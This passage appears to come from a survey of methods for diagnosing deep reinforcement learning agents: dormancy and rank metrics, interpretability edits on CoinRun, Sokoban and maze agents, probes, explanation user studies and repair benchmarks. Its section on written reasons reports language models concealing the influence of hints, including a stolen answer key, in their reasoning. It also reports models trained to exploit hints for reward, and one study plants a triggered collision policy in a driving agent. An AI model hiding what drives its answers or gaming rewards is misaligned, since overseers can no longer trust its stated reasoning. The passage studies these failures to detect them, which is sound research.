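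A unit is one of the intermediate values in a network, like h₁ and h₂ in the earlier two-pixel example. As the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, a unit that replaces negative totals with zero is dead if its total is negative for every input. Its output and gradient are then always zero, so training can't revive it directly. A dormant unit is nearly inactive, which usually means that its average activity, divided by the average for its layer, is below a small threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, a unit that averages 0.002 in a layer that averages 0.5 is dormant, because the ratio is 0.004. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the number of dormant units grew during reinforcement learning but stayed low in supervised learning, where a network trains on fixed examples with known answers.

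Effective rank measures how many independent patterns a layer uses. If all 500 units in a layer output fixed multiples of the same signal, the layer's effective rank is 1. To calculate it, a program separates the layer's activity into patterns and counts how many of the strongest it needs to reach, say, 99% of their total strength. If the strengths are 6, 3, 0.95 and 0.05, the first three make up 99.5% of the total, so the effective rank is 3. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that a collapse in effective rank was strongly associated with poor performance in networks that learn Q values.

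Later work has made both dormancy and effective rank look less dependable. In *PRIME* (2026), which trained teams of drones to provide emergency communications, about 40–45% of the units in a standard method became dormant, compared with 10–18% in the new one. But the standard method also had the higher effective rank, about 9 to 10 compared with 7. The paper attributes the higher rank to noise from dormant units. A third method had almost the same dormancy as the new one, yet its return dropped abruptly after about 2.5 million steps.

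How well a unit's activity reflects its ability to learn depends partly on the network's design. *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) found that resetting dormant units did not restore learning in a newer kind of network, where activity indicates little about that ability. It proposes measuring the units' gradients instead. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites counterexamples in which dormancy, rank, weight size and update size are all misleading. In *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), which studied image classifiers, effective rank ordered the training methods correctly on one set of tasks but not on another.

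A more direct test of plasticity is to train a copy of the network on a new task and measure how quickly it learns. This takes more computing but doesn't rely on a proxy. Even a perfect measure of plasticity wouldn't show whether the agent's current rule is right, and losing the ability to learn may not matter if nobody intends to train the agent further.

### Automatic checks

*Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that combines many of these readings to monitor training and issues warnings with likely causes. RLExplorer checks whether entropy rises, stagnates or fluctuates when it shouldn't, and whether the KL divergence between successive updates exceeds 0.1. It also checks for long runs of identical actions and exploration that ends too quickly. Many DQN programs calculate targets with a second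 copy of the network that they update only occasionally, and RLExplorer checks that these updates happen on schedule.

The researchers tested the tool on 11 faulty programs from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which contained 12 known faults. It correctly diagnosed 10 of them and increased running time by an average of 16.2%. It failed to diagnose a missing activation function and a mistake in calculating discounted rewards, though it did warn of a learning problem in the second case. With only 12 faults, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of correct diagnosis is about 52% to 98%.

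RLExplorer also gave warnings about problems not mentioned in the original posts. Bouchoucha and colleagues judged most of these relevant to the main fault, but they did not measure the rate of false alarms. That rate matters because the tool runs so many checks. If 20 independent checks each had a 5% chance of giving a warning in a healthy run, about 64% of healthy runs would produce at least one.

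In a second test, 15 people who worked with reinforcement learning tried to diagnose five faults planted in a simple DQN program. They diagnosed an average of 0.87 by hand in 15 minutes, and then 3.13 with RLExplorer in another 10. Everyone used the tool second, after studying the program, and the researchers had marked where the faults were. The result suggests that the warnings help people understand a fault, but not that they help people find one in unfamiliar code.

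Neither test of RLExplorer was designed around faults that leave the score looking good, like those in the Seaquest network. Programmers usually ask for help because their agent isn't learning, and the researchers chose to plant faults that affected the agent's reward. The results are therefore better evidence that internal readings can explain a bad score than that they can reveal a misleadingly good one.

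Bajaj describes a recent error that the score did not reveal. TRL, a widely used library for training language models, includes a version of DeepSeek's method. With one setting, the program corrected the penalty for drifting from the starting model with a single average for the whole answer instead of a separate ratio for each token. Loss and reward curves looked normal. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with DeepSeek's published specification. Bajaj argues that no measurement during training could have revealed it, but also lists an audit of the per-token ratios as a way to detect it. He reports no experiment on how much the error harmed the models.

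## Reading features, plans and reasons from inside the agent

Entropy, explained variance and counts of dormant units show how training is going, but not what the agent has learned to respond to. Researchers using other diagnostics claim to find this in the network itself, as a detector for some object, a planned route or, in a language model, a written reason. They can test such a claim by changing the detector, route or reason. If the agent relies on part of its network to detect an obstacle, removing that part should make the agent hit that obstacle more often without changing the rest of its play.

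### Object detectors in a CoinRun agent

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI ran this test on a CoinRun agent they had trained with PPO for about two billion steps. Its network received one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time and had no memory. The coin gives the only reward, so the critic's forecast was roughly the probability that the agent would finish the level.

The researchers studied the third of five layers that scan the image. It has 32 channels, one grid for each visual pattern. They first calculated how much each value in these grids contributed to the forecast. The gradient alone can mislead here. Suppose a coin detector raises the forecast by 0.1 for each unit of activity up to 4 units, and has no further effect beyond that. At an activity of 5 the gradient is zero, although the detector has raised the forecast by 0.4. The researchers therefore used integrated gradients, a method that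 scales the whole layer up from zero to its actual activity and averages the gradient along the way:

contribution = activity × average gradient

In the example, the average gradient is 0.1 × 4/5 = 0.08, and multiplying by 5 gives 0.4. Over the whole layer, the contributions add up to the difference between the forecast and what it would be with every channel at zero.

A few thousand screens produce too many contributions to read individually, so the researchers compressed them with non-negative matrix factorisation. They made a table with a row for each position on each screen and a column for each channel, then approximated every row as a sum of a few patterns in varying amounts. If positions with a coin always drew on channels 3 and 7 in a ratio of 2 to 1, for instance, one pattern would cover them all. The amounts can't be negative, so the patterns can't cancel each other out. The researchers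 labelled each pattern by looking at the patches of screen where it was strongest. One responded to coins, one to buzzsaws and one to enemies moving left.

The researchers then drew the patterns in colour over recordings of play and went through some of the agent's failures step by step. The agent failed about one level in 200. In one case, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. With no memory of the buzzsaw, the agent drifted too far right and hit it when it came back into view. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. The researchers picked these cases by hand, so they don't show how many failures the method could explain.

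To find errors in the forecasts, the researchers looked for steps where things went much better or worse than the critic had forecast. At one such step the forecast jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the agent itself, crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. The researchers called these errors hallucinations. Each lasted a single step and had no effect on play, so return could not have revealed them.

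The stronger evidence comes from editing the weights. If v is the pattern for buzzsaws and a is the activity of the 32 channels at some position, the edit makes the next layer receive

a − (a·v / v·v) v

which is the same activity with the buzzsaw pattern taken out. The researchers ran each edited network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed:

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
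|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Each edit mostly caused the failures expected from the labels. The rise in failures involving enemies moving right may be a side effect of the second edit, since enemies can turn around.

The edits only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent hit one in 32.2% of levels. Removing the pattern therefore had only about 39% of the effect of making the buzzsaws invisible, and further edits could not raise this above about 50% without harming the agent's other skills. The network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the researchers hadn't found.

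These edits tested the agent's response to hazards, not its goal. The pattern for coins raised the forecast, but that does not show the agent was heading for the coin. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained ran past a coin that had been moved. The OpenAI researchers point out that a network could add 1 point to its forecast for the coin and 1 for the long wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Its forecasts would be much the same either way, because both objects appear at the end of every level.

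They also found that they could interpret the network only if it had trained on many levels. Agents trained on 100 levels completed more than 99.9% of those levels but only 62–64% of new ones, and two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of these agents' features to be interpretable. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed about 99% of new levels, and the researchers judged 70–96% of their features to be interpretable. The training score did not reveal the poor performance on new levels, since it was slightly higher for the agents that had memorised their training levels. Uninterpretable features suggested the problem, but running the agents on new levels showed it with less work and no need for judgement.

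### Probes and unused information

A probe is a small classifier used to test for a concept that the researcher has chosen beforehand. The researcher records the network's activity in many situations, labels each situation, and trains the probe to predict the label from the activity. A linear probe computes a score wₖ·g for each possible label k, where g is the activity and wₖ is a list of learned weights, and picks the label with the highest score.

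An accurate probe shows that the network encodes the information, but the agent may not use it. Suppose two units in a Ms. Pac-Man network are both active exactly when a ghost is near, but only the second affects the agent's moves. A probe could detect nearby ghosts perfectly from the first unit alone, yet changing that unit would not change how the agent plays.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found something like this in three language models acting as agents. In one task, the model had to cross a small grid, seeing only the squares next to it. The researchers trained a linear probe to rank the possible moves by how close each would bring the model to the goal on the part of the map revealed so far. In 34–58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. The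 probe also did well where the model needed to go round an obstacle, so it was not just picking the move that pointed towards the goal.

Pushing the activity along the probe's own direction had only limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues then learned a different direction by comparing situations in which the moves' true values differed, such as the same map with one square blocked or free. Changes along this direction influenced the models more reliably. In a simulated web shop, using the probe to decide when to make such changes raised one model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452. The best direction for reading a value was therefore not the best one for changing the model's choices. Because the researchers prompted existing models and did not train them on these tasks, their results are more useful as evidence of the limits of probes than as evidence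 of what reinforcement learning produces.

### Planned moves in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A type of agent called deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) plays Sokoban well without a built-in model of the game or a built-in planning procedure. It solves more levels when it gets a few idle steps at the start, which suggests that it plans, though other mechanisms could have the same effect.

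Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The researchers guessed that the agent would plan with two concepts: the direction from which it will next step onto a square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either concept could also take the value "never". They labelled every square from what the agent did later in the episode.

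Each probe received only the 32 numbers for one square and had just 160 weights, so it could do little of the planning computation itself. The probes did far better than ones that received the board instead of the agent's memory. Their readings, drawn as arrows, formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed when the initial route proved unworkable.

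To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers made 400 levels that each offered a short route and a long one, for the agent itself in half of them and for a box in the other half. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size:

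| Route changed | Weights added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | Probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | Probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random weights often worked too, and their success varied widely from one set to the next. Disrupting the memory of the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way. The clearest result is for the box's route in the third layer, where the probe's weights succeeded about 20 times as often as random ones.

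Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a harder test on a similar agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). They used difficult levels from a standard collection and tried to change single steps of the plan. The table gives each probe's accuracy, as an F1 score out of 100, and how often the agent's action changed as intended. The last column is more lenient, counting a success if the researchers could induce at least one alternative that didn't lead to an obvious dead end.

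| What the probe reads | Accuracy | Action changed | Any alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

In the 2024 study, the next box to move was about as easy to read from inside the agent as the agent's direction, but changing either had little effect on what the agent did. Bush and colleagues redirected the agent in more than 90% of attempts using the same concept. They edited several squares, on simple levels built for the purpose, while the 2024 study edited only the current square and left the rest of the plan unchanged, so it contradicted the edit.

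The agent in the 2024 study sometimes walks in circles before pushing a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Its plan, as read by the probe, changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so circling seems to give the agent more time to compute.

### Reading the plan without a probe

A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan directly from individual channels. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Changing these channels redirected boxes in 86.3% of attempts, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe, a difference within the margin of error. Redirecting the agent itself worked in 53.2% of attempts, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The researchers conclude that the probes had mixed the channels that carry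 the plan with others that only correlate with it. They also explain that the agent is harder to redirect than the boxes because the channels for its direction matter only when it isn't pushing a box.

Once the researchers knew which channels held the plan, they could work out from the weights how the network builds it. Some weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. These weights contain part of a model of how moves change the board. The theorem that general agents must have learned such a model does not cover an agent with a single task.

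They also reveal a small departure from the reward. The agent loses points for each step, so the reward favours short routes, but the values in the channels don't depend on a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that plan is the first to connect the box to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. In ordinary levels the first plan to connect is nearly always the shortest, so the return would hardly show the difference. This is a harmless example of what the third premise leads us to expect, since the researchers predicted a mistake from the network's weights and then produced it.

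### Moving the cheese inside a maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese near the top right corner. They first looked at its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and found that it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the paths split, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The agent's behaviour alone therefore showed that its rule was more complicated than "go to the corner".

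Halfway through the network, they found that 11 of 128 channels were active at the cheese's location. To test these channels, they replaced the channels' values with values recorded in a different maze. If the channels represent only the cheese's position, the replacement should affect the agent's moves only when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of mazes when the position differed and in 11% when it was the same, so the channels also carry something else.

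The researchers then changed one of the layer's 32,768 values, in a single channel, to 5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels helped slightly, but moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

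Another edit worked in only one direction. The researchers recorded the layer's activity with and without cheese in a maze and took the difference. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to. If the difference measured how strongly the agent was drawn to cheese, both edits should have worked. The results fit better with a signal that cheese is present, since removing that signal would change the agent's behavior but adding it a second time would not.

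### Written reasons

Language models trained by reinforcement learning usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it requires neither the weights nor a list of concepts to look for. But the reasoning may not state the model's actual decision rule, because a reward like DeepSeek's, which grades the final answer and the format, does not specifically reward an accurate account of what led to the answer.

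To check whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers can add a hint to a question and see whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the model changes its answer to match. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, which might be presented as a professor's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, or an answer key obtained without permission. The models switched to the answer in a written hint in 10,276 cases. A second language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models from 39.7% to 89.9%.

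Two earlier figures were much lower. Young cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, but his hints were more explicit and his judge may have been more lenient. How much the judge matters is the subject of a companion paper. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for telltale phrases found acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of three language models for the unclear ones raised this to 82.6%, well above the single judge's 69.7%. The results for each kind of hint show where the panel method and the single judge differ:

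| Hint | Phrases and panel | Single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer in the question's data tags | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Answer the grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer. The choice of method also changed which models ranked best, and one model fell from first place to seventh.

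The lowest figure in the table may also be too low. A model's answer can change for an unrelated reason and happen to match the hinted option, in which case the model has no influence from the hint to acknowledge. With the hint about an earlier answer, only 650 of 5,976 answers changed to the hinted option, so accidental matches would make up a larger share of these cases than of those for the other hints.

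Written reasoning can still help find a wrong rule when the rate of mention is low, because the rule usually affects many answers. If a model mentions a cue in only 14% of the answers it affects, and each answer is independent, the chance of at least one mention in ten answers is about 78%. At 2%, the chance is about 18%. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found rates below 2% after reinforcement learning had trained models to exploit hints for reward, which is the case a designer would most want to detect. Anyone who sees only the final answer learns even less. By a rough keyword count, Young's models mentioned the hint in 87.5% of their reasoning but in only 28.6% of their answers.

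A model's written reasoning can also mislead about when the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B from their activity partway through the reasoning. On fairly easy questions, the probes could often predict the answer near the start, long before another model could by reading the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the model reading the text improved at more similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

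A causal test also supports this finding. When the researchers cut the reasoning short on easy questions and asked for an answer at once, the model usually gave the same answer it would have reached anyway. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. Much of the reasoning on easy questions therefore had little influence on the answer.

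Accuracy is a poor guide to any of this. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how much models relied on earlier steps that their written argument did not call for. This reliance was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right.

### Labour, chosen concepts and missed mechanisms

Reading an agent's network takes much more work than reading its written reasoning. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of one Sokoban agent by hand and could not find a pattern in 21 of them. That network has about 1.3 million weights, far fewer than a language model. Further agents of the same design may take less work. For four more training runs, the researchers automatically labelled channels by how well each channel predicted later moves, and found the same main mechanisms.

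AI systems can now do part of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of six AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it formed plans. Chung also co-wrote the original study by Bush and colleagues. Without web access, the team recovered an average of 75.8% of that study's findings. It was better at finding concepts with probes than at using those concepts to change the Sokoban agent's behaviour, and it missed that the agent plans from both ends. The models may have seen the original paper in training, and they knew from the question to look for plans, so an agent nobody has studied would be a harder test.

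Probes also depend on what the researcher thinks to look for, so a failed probe is weak evidence that something is absent. The 2024 Sokoban study found no sign that the agent compared plans by their value, and reported with low confidence that it did not search among them. The 2025 study found that competing routes suppressed each other, and suggested that a route's strength in the channels works somewhat like a value. Boppana and colleagues got near-chance results from ordinary linear probes, and succeeded only with probes that combined activity from many points in the text.

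A probe can accurately predict one feature by reading another that is correlated with it. In standard Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that a probe trained to read the ball's height would work almost as well on a network that tracked only the paddle. A researcher would have to make the two heights differ, as the altered versions of Pong do, to tell which one the network represents.

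Altering the environment can also show how much researchers have missed when reading an agent's internals. Making buzzsaws invisible hurt the CoinRun agent's performance more than editing its network did, and real cheese attracted the maze agent more than edited activity did. A plan is not an object in the game, so researchers can't hide or move it. Taufeeque and colleagues instead erased the information that channels in the agent's network carried over from earlier steps. Erasing it from the 59 channels they had identified as carrying the plan cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 cut the share by 10.5%. The agent therefore also relies on some memory outside the plan they could read.

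## Whether diagnostics help people and coding agents find and fix faults

Editing the CoinRun, Sokoban and maze agents showed that researchers had correctly identified parts of each network, but not whether this kind of analysis would help someone whose agent has an unknown fault. A heat map did help with the miswired Seaquest network, but one success isn't enough to tell how often diagnostics help. Researchers can measure this by planting a fault and comparing how well people find or repair it with and without a diagnostic.

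### Four meanings of a helpful explanation

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, list three standards that researchers already use to judge explanations of agents, and propose a fourth:

- **People feel that they understand the agent.** Researchers ask them to rate their satisfaction or trust.
- **A simpler model matches the agent.** Researchers extract a set of rules or a decision tree and measure how closely it reproduces the agent's choices.
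- **People can predict the agent.** Researchers ask what it will do next.
- **People can repair the agent.** Researchers measure how well it performs afterwards.

An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another. In standard Pong, for example, the rule "follow the opponent's paddle" would match a ball-tracking agent's moves on nearly every screen. But anyone who trusted the rule would wrongly expect the agent to fail when the opponent disappears.

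Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) give a recent example of the second standard in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*. They extract logical rules from an agent's recorded decisions and measure how well the rules match its behaviour for each action. These measures showed changes during training that the overall return did not. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) favour the third standard for debugging in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, and extend it from predicting an agent's next action to predicting its goal.

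### Confidence without accuracy

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people to identify agents' goals in Ms. Pac-Man. They trained four DQN agents with different rewards: one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. Each person saw a screen with an explanation of the agent's behaviour and chose among the four goals. Everyone answered four questions for each kind of explanation, then rated how well it had helped them understand:

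| Explanation | Correct answers | Understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA heat map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With 400 answers for each explanation, it would usually be right between 21% and 29% of the time, so the last two results are no better than chance. The description in words got almost the same rating as the video, although people who used it were right about half as often. When people said they were very confident in an answer based on that description, they were right only 20.8% of the time.

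The heat map misled people in a consistent way. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assume the network needs the same information for a goal as they would. SARFA might still have accurately shown what affected the agent's next move.

The most successful explanation showed the agent's behaviour over time, which doesn't require looking inside the network. Towers had helped develop both this method and the runner-up. No group in the study watched ordinary videos, so the study can't show whether choosing a clip of a similar situation was better than choosing one at random.

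### An agent that could not see its own ship

A fault that people can't see by watching the agent is a better test of an explanation. Olson and colleagues created one in Space Invaders by hiding from the agent the part of the screen that contains the player's ship (*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, 2021). After 160 million training steps, the flawed agent scored about the same as a normal one.

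Each explanation shows the original screen, a version redrawn by a generative network so that the agent would choose a different action, and a third picture that highlights the changes. The ship sometimes moved in the screens redrawn for the normal agent, but never in those for the flawed agent, because the ship's position could not affect that agent's choice. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) shows the same contrast in examples from a later method.

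Thirty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent playing one full game. They then said which agent was flawed and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They answered again after studying ten screens with explanations for each agent. The number who picked the flawed agent rose from 17 (57%) to 27 (90%), and the share who identified the exact flaw rose from zero to 60%.

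A second group of 30 saw real screens from the agent's past games instead of redrawn ones. A program searched 25 million recorded steps for the most similar situation in which the agent had acted differently. The real screens often differed from the original in many ways at once, so it was hard to tell which difference mattered. This group also answered twice, and the number who identified the flawed agent fell from 19 to 14, which could be chance. A second attempt alone therefore probably doesn't explain the first group's improvement. Everyone in both groups said they found the explanations useful.

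This is good evidence that an explanation can reveal a fault that neither the score nor a video shows. But Olson and colleagues chose the fault partly because it was hard to see. Other faults they tried were easy to spot by watching. When they blocked half the screen, the agent played only in the visible half, and when they hid the bullets, it spent most of the game under the barriers. The participants also knew that one agent was faulty and had a list of four possible causes, which a designer usually doesn't have.

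### Choosing which moments to watch

An explanation can also be a selection of clips from the agent's play. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with three agents that played a version of Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. One agent was well tuned. A second saw cars from so far away that it became too cautious. A third lost 10,000 points, instead of 200, for drowning and never learned to cross the river. These agents stored their values in a table, not a deep network.

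The researchers compared 11 ways of choosing clips, based on measures such as the agent's value estimates and how certain it was of its action. They analysed answers from 77 people, each of whom saw six of the 11 kinds. For one question, participants said where on the screen each agent spent its time, and the researchers scored how far the answers differed from the agents' records, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the greatest possible difference. For the cautious agent, the difference was 0.70 with clips of high-value moments and 0.04 with clips of uncertain moments. For the well-tuned agent, high-value clips led to more accurate answers, with a difference of 0.09 against 0.37 for clips of uncertain moments.

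No method of choosing clips worked for every agent. Showing only an agent's worst moments made the good agent look poor, and showing only its best moments hid problems. The agents reached levels 4.6, 2.0 and 1.0 on average, so anyone could have told them apart immediately from their scores. The experiment therefore tests whether clips give an accurate impression of an agent, not whether they reveal faults that can't be seen from its return.

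*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes ASQ-IT, a tool that lets people request specific clips of an agent's behavior. A user describes how a clip should start and end, and can add conditions on what happens in between. For example, the user might ask for clips in which a simulated car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The tool then searches recorded drives for matches.

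In the main test, the car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. A different policy then took over and tried to cause a collision. Eight graduate students looked for the trigger with ASQ-IT, and five used HIGHLIGHTS, which automatically selects clips of important moments. Four of the eight ASQ-IT users and one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users found the exact trigger. If the tools were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to ASQ-IT about 32% of the time.

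After two example videos, four of the five students using HIGHLIGHTS had included the correct trigger among their first guesses, compared with two of the eight using ASQ-IT. Three HIGHLIGHTS users later gave up the right answer for a broader one because they couldn't request the clips that would have confirmed it. ASQ-IT therefore seems more useful for testing guesses than for coming up with them. It also treats the agent as a black box, so its success isn't evidence that looking inside the network helps.

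### Checking predictions against the rules of the game

Some agents choose actions by predicting what will happen next, and people can check these predictions without waiting for the agent to lose. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) checked the predictions of an agent that played Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which two players send troops to destroy each other's bases. The agent won 80–90% of its games against various other agents. Before each move, it used learned models to predict the next states of the game and its chance of winning from them.

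The researchers' tool stores these predictions in a database and lets people search for ones that break a rule. A base in this game can never regain health, but in one game that the agent lost, the agent's developers found 26,540 predictions out of 103,520 in which one of the enemy's bases gained more than 5 points of health. The agent also predicted troops that no building could have produced, and neither error could be detected from its win rate.

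After a short tutorial, seven graduate students who had taken a reinforcement learning course tried the tool for about 90 minutes. They wrote 126 rules, of which 98 followed logically from the game, 12 described things that should usually be true, and 16 were mistaken. Many of the rules were unlike any of the examples they had seen.

The study had no comparison group, and the researchers did not correct the errors to see if the agent then won more games. An impossible prediction may do no harm if it doesn't change which action looks best. The method also needs an agent whose predictions people can read, such as the health of a base, so it wouldn't work on the hidden activity of an ordinary network.

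### Repairing an agent with its own rules

Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, went on to repair their agents without retraining them. Their method, LEGIBLE, has three steps:

1. Extract short rules from the agent's recorded choices and Q estimates, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north and no food that way".
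2. Extend each rule to situations that people consider equivalent, for example by turning the Pac-Man board a quarter-turn or swapping left and right on a road.
3. Enforce the extended rules while the agent plays, and see whether its return rises.

If the return rises significantly, the agent had probably learned something useful in one situation but failed to apply it in others. The researchers then combine the rules that helped.

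They tried this on DQN agents in six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. The largest gain was on highway-fast, where the average return rose from 48.1 to 193.8. The paper gives this gain as 273%, although the averages imply about 303%. Training the agents for twice as long raised the return only to 74.3. On the full-sized Pac-Man level with power capsules, the gain was 27%, while extra training made no improvement. At a road intersection, return rose only from 11.5 to 12.7.

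It is less clear that the extracted rules correctly diagnosed the faults. As a control, the researchers generated random rules with similar lengths and conditions. The extracted rules were more likely than the random ones to reveal a weakness on eight of the 11 tasks, but not on highway-fast, where 20% of the random rule sets raised the return significantly, compared with 12% of the extracted ones. The agents may have been so poor at this task that many different restrictions would have helped. The researchers don't report a repair built from the best random rules, which would have been a useful comparison.

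### A proposed repair test

In August 2026, Rachum and colleagues proposed EvalXRL, a benchmark that would compare many explanation methods by the repairs they lead to. A coding agent (a language model that can write and run programs) takes the developer's role because it is much cheaper and faster than recruiting people. It receives a broken reinforcement learning agent, the training code and one explanation method, which it can use as often as its budget allows. It can change the code and retrain the broken agent before submitting a repair.

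The planned faults include:

- a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99 in a treasure hunt on a small grid
- a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high in a data centre's cooling system
- a cooling agent that trained on summer weather but has to work in winter
- a traffic controller that switches its lights back and forth, which lets more cars through each second while the queues grow.

With a discount factor of 0.3, a 10-point treasure counts for less than a 1-point treasure that is two steps closer, since 10 × 0.3² = 0.9. The agent therefore settles for small treasures nearby.

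A program that the coding agent can't alter measures the result:

repair score = (repaired − broken) / (sound − broken)

Each term is an agent's performance, and the main score is always between 0 and 1. If the broken agent scores 40, a sound agent 100 and the repaired agent 85, the repair score is 45/60 = 0.75.

The benchmark has two controls. In the first, the coding agent has no explanation method and must work from the code and its own experiments. If it scores 0.60 this way and 0.75 with an explanation method, only the difference of 0.15 counts as the method's contribution. In the second, the coding agent receives a plain description of the fault. Its score then shows how much of the difficulty lies in repairing the fault rather than finding the cause.

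The first control could be hard to beat, because a capable coding agent may notice a discount factor of 0.3 just by reading the code. Rachum and colleagues also predict that at least one method will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom rather than the cause. They presented only a design and left the first trial for a follow-up paper.

### When scoring repairs by return is circular

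Return can be used to judge diagnostic tools, even though they are meant to reveal what return misses, if the scoring program uses the right reward and tests the agent where the fault matters. Suppose a fault cuts the reward for a large treasure from 10 points to 1.5 during training, and the agent learns to collect small treasures. If the scoring program still awards 10 points for the large one, a higher score means the agent has become better at the intended task.

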